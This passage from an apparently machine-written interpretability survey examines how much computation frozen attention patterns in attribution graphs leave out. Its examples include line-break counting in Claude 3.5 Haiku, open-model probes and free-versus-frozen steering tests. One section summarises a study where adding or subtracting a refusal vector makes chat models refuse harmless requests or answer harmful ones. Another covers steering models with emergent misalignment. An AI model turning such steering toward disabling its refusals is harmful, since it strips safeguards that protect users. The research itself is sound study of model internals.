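A frozen graph is well suited to that last step, in which features already present at the final token combine, but poorly suited to the comparison of count and width. The researchers' first graph had edges from the previous line break to features that predict a new one. These edges show that the break mattered, but not why the heads attended to it. The current count influences attention through the query, so the graph has no edge for that influence.

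In the QK attribution, the largest key feature was for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the largest query feature was for a current count of 35 to 50. This pair suggested the general rule, but it could also describe a head that responds only to medium-length lines. The researchers found the rule by passing every count and every width through the head's weights, which showed that the best-matching count and width differed by a nearly constant amount.

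The features were still a necessary starting point. The team had first tried probes and patching without a graph and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that line width and character count were separate quantities. But they say that features alone impose a "complexity tax", because the features break one smooth curve into many interacting pieces.

### Causal tests and illusions

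To test the representation, the researchers removed the six-dimensional space of counts from one early layer. This hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't. They also replaced the count at the end of the aluminum prompt with the average representation of other counts, which changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line. Similar experiments worked for the number of characters remaining.

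These results are strong evidence that the model uses the counts, but weaker evidence about the boundary heads, because the replacement changed the residual stream for every later component, not just those heads' queries. The evidence for the rotation is the heads' weights and their measured attention, which peaks at different distances from the end of the line, as expected from the weights.

The researchers tested attention more directly with what they call visual illusions. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of code changes. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

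They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. The model originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79, and a line break usually remained its top prediction. The few pairs that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention away from the usual tokens also tended to lower the probability more. This is only a correlation, and the pairs could also have other effects. Still, the researchers had predicted the illusion from the heads' behavior on other text, which makes coincidence less likely.

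### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in five families of open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the breaks. They also trained a linear probe at each layer to read the number of characters since the last break.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
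|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for family) | 0.363 | 6 |

Most of the models had a smooth curve of counts, and three dimensions captured over 90% of its variance. The curve was much less orderly in GPT-2. Pythia-410M did far better than the largest GPT-2, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more.

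However, a model needs more than a count that a probe can detect to predict line breaks well. The probe worked about equally well in the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicted many more breaks. The smaller model may fail to compare the count with the line width. In Gemma-3-4B, the probe worked poorly even though the Gemma family predicts breaks well. The model may represent the count in a way that a linear probe doesn't detect well.

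The study couldn't settle this, because it didn't examine attention heads. Every text also had the same line width, so the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to about 150, and a probe for one would work almost as well for the other. The results support the curve of counts in open models, but they don't test whether boundary heads rotate it.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested for such rotations in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. The representations formed clean one-dimensional curves when the model could get the value from the token itself, but had more dimensions or no coherent shape when it had to combine information from several positions or work out a meaning. This makes Claude's character count look unusual, since the model has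 to add it up over a whole line.

The heads also varied. For indentation, rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models, and it kept the values in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77. For number size, the correlation in Qwen3-4B was at most 0.23, so the heads transformed the values without preserving their order. Patching confirmed that the models used the information in all these representations. The geometry that explains line breaking in Claude is therefore one way to compare quantities, but other tasks and models may need a different explanation.

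### A line-width head that also reads years

One of the heads that measure line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku has other uses. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, it attends from a line break to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning (such as from "ability" to "interpret"), and from the second part of a year to the first (such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model splits in two).

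The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three cases, so it probably does three unrelated jobs. A full test would split the head into three simpler ones and check that together they reproduce the original, which the researchers haven't done.

When the researchers tried each year in turn in an otherwise unchanged prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attribution for individual years gave a sensible answer but did not show this limit. A feature for "1" in the key interacted with a feature for the three-digit ending in the query, which suggests that the head joins the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999.

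Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. Each attribution was for a year on which the head attended, and 1776 and 1900 would both seem to support the broader rule. An attribution for 1990 might have exposed the problem, but the earlier examples gave no reason to choose that year. The researchers found the limit by varying the input, and they don't explain why it falls at 1986.

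## How much computation the fixed patterns hold

Researchers chose to study induction, multiple choice, entity binding and line breaking partly because they all depend on where attention heads attend, so these cases can't show how much a frozen attention pattern leaves out on an ordinary prompt. That amount has to be measured, and most published figures measure other things.

### The free-versus-frozen test

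The most direct test steers the same feature twice. In one run, the model recomputes its attention patterns after the change. In the other, the researcher holds every pattern at its original value. If L is a measure of the output, such as a logit difference, then

attention share = (L_free − L_frozen) / (L_free − L_original)

A feature's attention share is the fraction of its whole effect that disappears when the attention patterns can't change. For the head that reads from two tokens, one supplying +1 and the other −1, removing the query feature lowers the output from 0.762 to 0 with free patterns and has no effect with frozen ones, so the attention share is 100%.

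The result is less clear when content and attention change together. If the researcher also erases the first token's content, the output falls by 1.262 with free patterns and by 0.881 with frozen ones, so freezing misses 30% of the effect. In a reverse test that keeps the original content and inserts only the new patterns, the output falls by 0.762, or 60% of the whole effect. The two percentages differ because only the first includes the interaction between content and attention, so a careful study would report both.

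The test is further complicated because other heads can compensate for an intervention by changing their patterns, so freezing those patterns can make the intervention stronger. When Kamath and colleagues froze them, they had to steer fewer than half as many heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from copying "Sally". Suppose that removing a feature lowers a logit by 2 through content and by 1 through attention, and that later heads then restore 1 by changing their patterns. The logit falls by 2 whether the patterns are free or frozen, so the measured attention share is zero even though attention matters. A third run could expose this by freezing all patterns except those of the heads that read the feature directly.

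Software for such tests already exists. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues can recompute features after an intervention, hold MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, or measure only direct effects. With its default backend, users can also make any other change to the model's activations, including holding attention patterns constant. Nobody seems to have published results from using it to compare free and frozen attention patterns over a set of prompts.

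### Refusal depends little on the patterns

Two studies from 2026 ran versions of the test with other kinds of steering and got nearly opposite results. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added a "refusal" vector to the residual stream of three chat models, which makes them refuse harmless requests, or subtracted it, which makes them answer harmful ones. Before each new token, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights, and inserted them at every layer of the steered run. They also tried freezing the value vectors instead. The table shows how many of 100 requests of each kind the steered models answered.

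| Model and requests | Nothing frozen | Patterns frozen | Values frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, harmful | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B, harmful | 83 | 70 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, harmless | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmless | 3 | 14 | 99 |
| Qwen 3 8B, harmless | 2 | 7 | 49 |

Freezing the patterns weakened the steering by 8.83 percentage points on average, compared with 64 points for freezing the values. The 8.83 points would have to be divided by the whole steering effect to give an attention share. For the harmful requests, that share would be 8–18% if the unsteered models refused all of them, and higher if they answered some.

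This is good evidence that refusal steering works mainly by changing what heads copy. It says less about the features in an attribution graph, because Cheng and colleagues added the same vector v to every token. Leaving aside normalization and rotary embeddings, an attention score then becomes

(x_t + v)ᵀ W_QK (x_s + v) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s + vᵀ W_QK x_s + x_tᵀ W_QK v + vᵀ W_QK v

The last two terms are the same for every token s that the head could read, so softmax cancels them. The direct change to the keys therefore has no effect on attention. The change to the query affects attention only if it shifts some tokens' scores more than others. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a paper on the side effects of steering, also derives this condition. This cancellation does not occur for a feature that is active on a single token, such as the "correct answer" feature on one option of a multiple-choice question.

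Steering could still affect attention indirectly in the frozen runs. The unsteered model computed its attention patterns on text that the steered model had already written, so an early "I'm sorry" could change later attention patterns.

Using multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues found in the Transformer Circuits Thread that refusal can act through attention when the task requires choosing a token. The models and the representations of refusal differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But answering "B" requires picking out one earlier token from several candidates, unlike starting a refusal, so the attention share may depend as much on the output being measured as on the feature.

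### Following a chain depends on them heavily

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times. They trained a linear layer to steer the model to a particular next step by altering the residual stream between loops. They then swapped attention patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same input.

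In one task, small models followed links in a graph. In the other, Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, read sentences about people passing a letter along and had to say who held it after eight transfers. The table shows how often each run gave the answer the steering was meant to produce.

| Run | Graph walks | Letter transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.2% | 0% |
| Steered, with free patterns | 99.7% | 98.0% |
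| Steered, with unsteered patterns | 68.1% | 0% |
| Unsteered, with steered patterns | 61.6% | 96.9% |

The attention share is 100% for the letter transfers and 52% for the graph walks. The reverse test gives 99% and 37%. The 52% may be too low, because Wu and colleagues exchanged patterns at only one token in one layer of the graph models, so the other patterns could still change in response to the steering. Inserting steered patterns also helped some graph models more than others, which suggests that other parts of the residual stream have to be in a suitable state.

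A further experiment separated the choice of token from its content. The researchers gave Ouro attention patterns from a run with a different set of transfers. In 71.1% of cases, the model then answered with what its own prompt contained at the place those patterns pointed to, as we would expect if the patterns select a sentence and the values supply its content.

These tasks consist almost entirely of lookups, and the 16 heads that the researchers patched in Ouro were chosen for their role in the task. The results therefore belong near the top of the range. The refusal results probably belong near the bottom, and neither study sampled ordinary text.

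*Feature-Resolved Attention* splits attention into interactions between features and uses them to steer models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. Intervening on the QK circuit gave close to 40% more control over the misalignment than conventional steering. This shows that queries and keys can be an effective place to intervene, but not how much of the misbehavior normally depends on them, since an intervention can work through a route that the model uses little.

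### Why the usual figures don't isolate attention

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Not all of the failures are due to frozen attention. Lindsey and colleagues found that error nodes often block the path to the important circuits, and a graph can also fail because it is too complicated or leaves out suppressed features.

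The success rate of one quarter of prompts is also hard to interpret. A researcher may be satisfied with a graph that explains how a fact leads to an answer, even if it leaves out why the model attended to that fact. The researchers also chose the prompts themselves and judged whether the graphs gave insight.

When the original model and the local replacement model are given the same disturbance, their responses one layer later have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues found values between 0.6 and 0.8 in separate tests that changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector, or added a random vector. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of at least 0.36 on this scale, so most of the early disagreement was in direction rather than size.

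Attention patterns cause none of this disagreement, including its growth over further layers, because the researchers froze them in the original model too. Even if the two models matched perfectly, the graph could still omit every effect on attention.

The compensation that Kamath and colleagues observed does involve attention, but their figure counts heads on one prompt already known to depend on token selection. It doesn't measure how much of a feature's effect passes through the patterns. Counts of the heads and token pairs behind each edge, such as those in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), describe how widely a model spreads its copying, and they don't measure that share either. The replacement and completeness scores are computed with the patterns fixed.

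### Prompts that frozen graphs explain well

Frozen graphs have given useful and testable explanations of several behaviors. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. In the graph, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another runs from the name, promoting basketball and inhibiting football. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but much less effect on the features of the other path, as expected if the two run in parallel.

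Their graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 shows some features estimating the size of the sum while others work out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6. The model answered 91, so this account of the digits is incomplete.

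Attention still has to bring both numbers to the equals sign, but choosing between them is not the difficult part. Addition gives the same result in either order, so the model doesn't need to keep track of which number came first, as it would in subtraction.

The strongest example is probably the two-step recall of Austin from Dallas, because replacing the graph's Texas features with California ones changed Gemma-2 2B's answer from Austin to Sacramento. A graph that omits the causes of attention can therefore identify an intermediate step that the model uses.

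### What a trace of attention adds to the Dallas prompt

Franco and colleagues traced the same model on "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with ACC++, a method for finding the signals that made each head attend where it did. In their account, the model recognizes Dallas as a city directly from the word's embedding. Information about "state" moves to "containing", which the model then matches with "Dallas". At the final word, "is", head 16.3 brings in information from "capital". The MLP in layer 17 then adds a signal that directs head 18.5 toward geographic associations. Head 18.5 attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the final token, where later layers strengthen it.

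The frozen graph doesn't explain why head 18.5 reads from "Dallas". The ACC++ trace gives a partial explanation. Some of its automatic descriptions of the signals, such as "predictable continuations", could apply to almost any sentence, and it doesn't explain why the MLP in layer 17 sent its signal.

In the frozen graph, Texas comes between Dallas and Austin, whereas Franco and colleagues describe a head moving "Austin" directly from the word "Dallas". Both accounts could be right if an MLP at "Dallas" had already computed the state and its capital, because a transcoder could follow the steps inside the MLP but ACC++ would not. Neuronpedia has published a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes, which shows both attention and MLP steps but uses trained replacements for the attention layers.

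The missing explanation may not matter much for this prompt, because Dallas is the only place mentioned. If the prompt instead said that Ann lives in Dallas and Bob lives in Oakland, then asked for the capital of Bob's state, the model would need the same kind of recall, but picking the right city would be half of the problem. A frozen graph could still show the steps from Oakland to California to Sacramento, but it would not explain why the model started from Oakland rather than Dallas.

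### The missing influence of "National"

In the frozen graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. The graph also contains features for being in an acronym and for an N at the start of one, and both support the answer.

A simpler possibility is that the model has little further use for "National" because the prompt already contains the N. The frozen graph would look the same in both cases. Removing the features on "National", once with attention patterns frozen and once with them free, could distinguish the two. If the answer changed only with free patterns, the suspicion would be correct. If it changed in neither run, the word probably matters little, unless other heads had compensated. Nobody seems to have reported this test, although the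 prompt has been a standard illustration of the method since 2025.

### A special class of tasks or part of nearly every one?

One view is that token selection is central to a recognizable class of tasks, such as looking things up and comparing options, and that frozen graphs work well enough for other tasks. The recall, addition and refusal results support this view. In their work on image generators, Mazur and colleagues also accept frozen patterns, but for the practical reason that they keep the analysis tractable. They call the causes of attention a "separate, harder problem."

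The opposing view is that selection is part of almost everything a language model does. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is central to many kinds of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues think that many graphs are useless unless they explain it. Even the Dallas prompt contains several attention steps that need explaining. *Don't Lose Focus* adds evidence from ordinary benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics and commonsense questions. Steering the queries moved attention away from tokens that mattered for these tasks and lowered performance. Stronger steering shifted attention more.

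That evidence shows that models need to attend to the right tokens, which few people would dispute. People disagree about how often an attention weight depends on something a researcher wants explained. A head that always attends to the previous word needs one explanation for all prompts, while a head that selects between Dallas and Oakland needs a new one each time. On this reading, the attention share depends on the prompt and the change being made to it, so it can't be determined from a list of task types.

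A broad test comparing free and frozen attention patterns could show how much computation the fixed patterns hold. Ameisen and colleagues have removed every active feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts with the patterns frozen. Repeating those runs with free patterns would be an easy start. They also use a larger set of 260 short passages to evaluate graphs. In one, the model has to continue a passage about projection with "projected", which it might partly copy from earlier words. In another, it completes "optically" with "coupled", which may need little more than knowledge of a common phrase. The set therefore probably contains both prompts that involve copying and prompts that rely mostly on known phrases.

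The test should cover features that the graph discards as well as those it keeps, because pruning removes features that act only through queries. With about 100 active features per token, a 50-token passage has about 5,000. Running the model twice for each feature, over 260 such passages, would take about 2.6 million runs, which is a lot but feasible for a small model. Testing a random sample of features would take fewer runs.

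The results should appear as a distribution, because very different results can have the same average. An average attention share of 20% could mean that every prompt has a share of 20%, which would support the view that selection is part of nearly every task. It could also mean that one prompt in five has a share of 100% and the rest have none, which would support the view that selection is limited to a special class of tasks.

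Researchers could repeat the comparison between the original model and the local replacement model, letting attention patterns change only in the original. This would show how much freezing the patterns reduces agreement at each layer, with the existing figure of about 0.8 as the baseline.

To measure the success rate, researchers would need a different kind of study. They could draw prompts at random, have people who didn't build the graphs judge the graphs, and record whether each failure came from attention, error nodes, suppressed features or complexity. The more than 7,000 graphs that users had made on Neuronpedia by August 2025 wouldn't be a suitable sample, because people tend to choose prompts they expect to be interesting.
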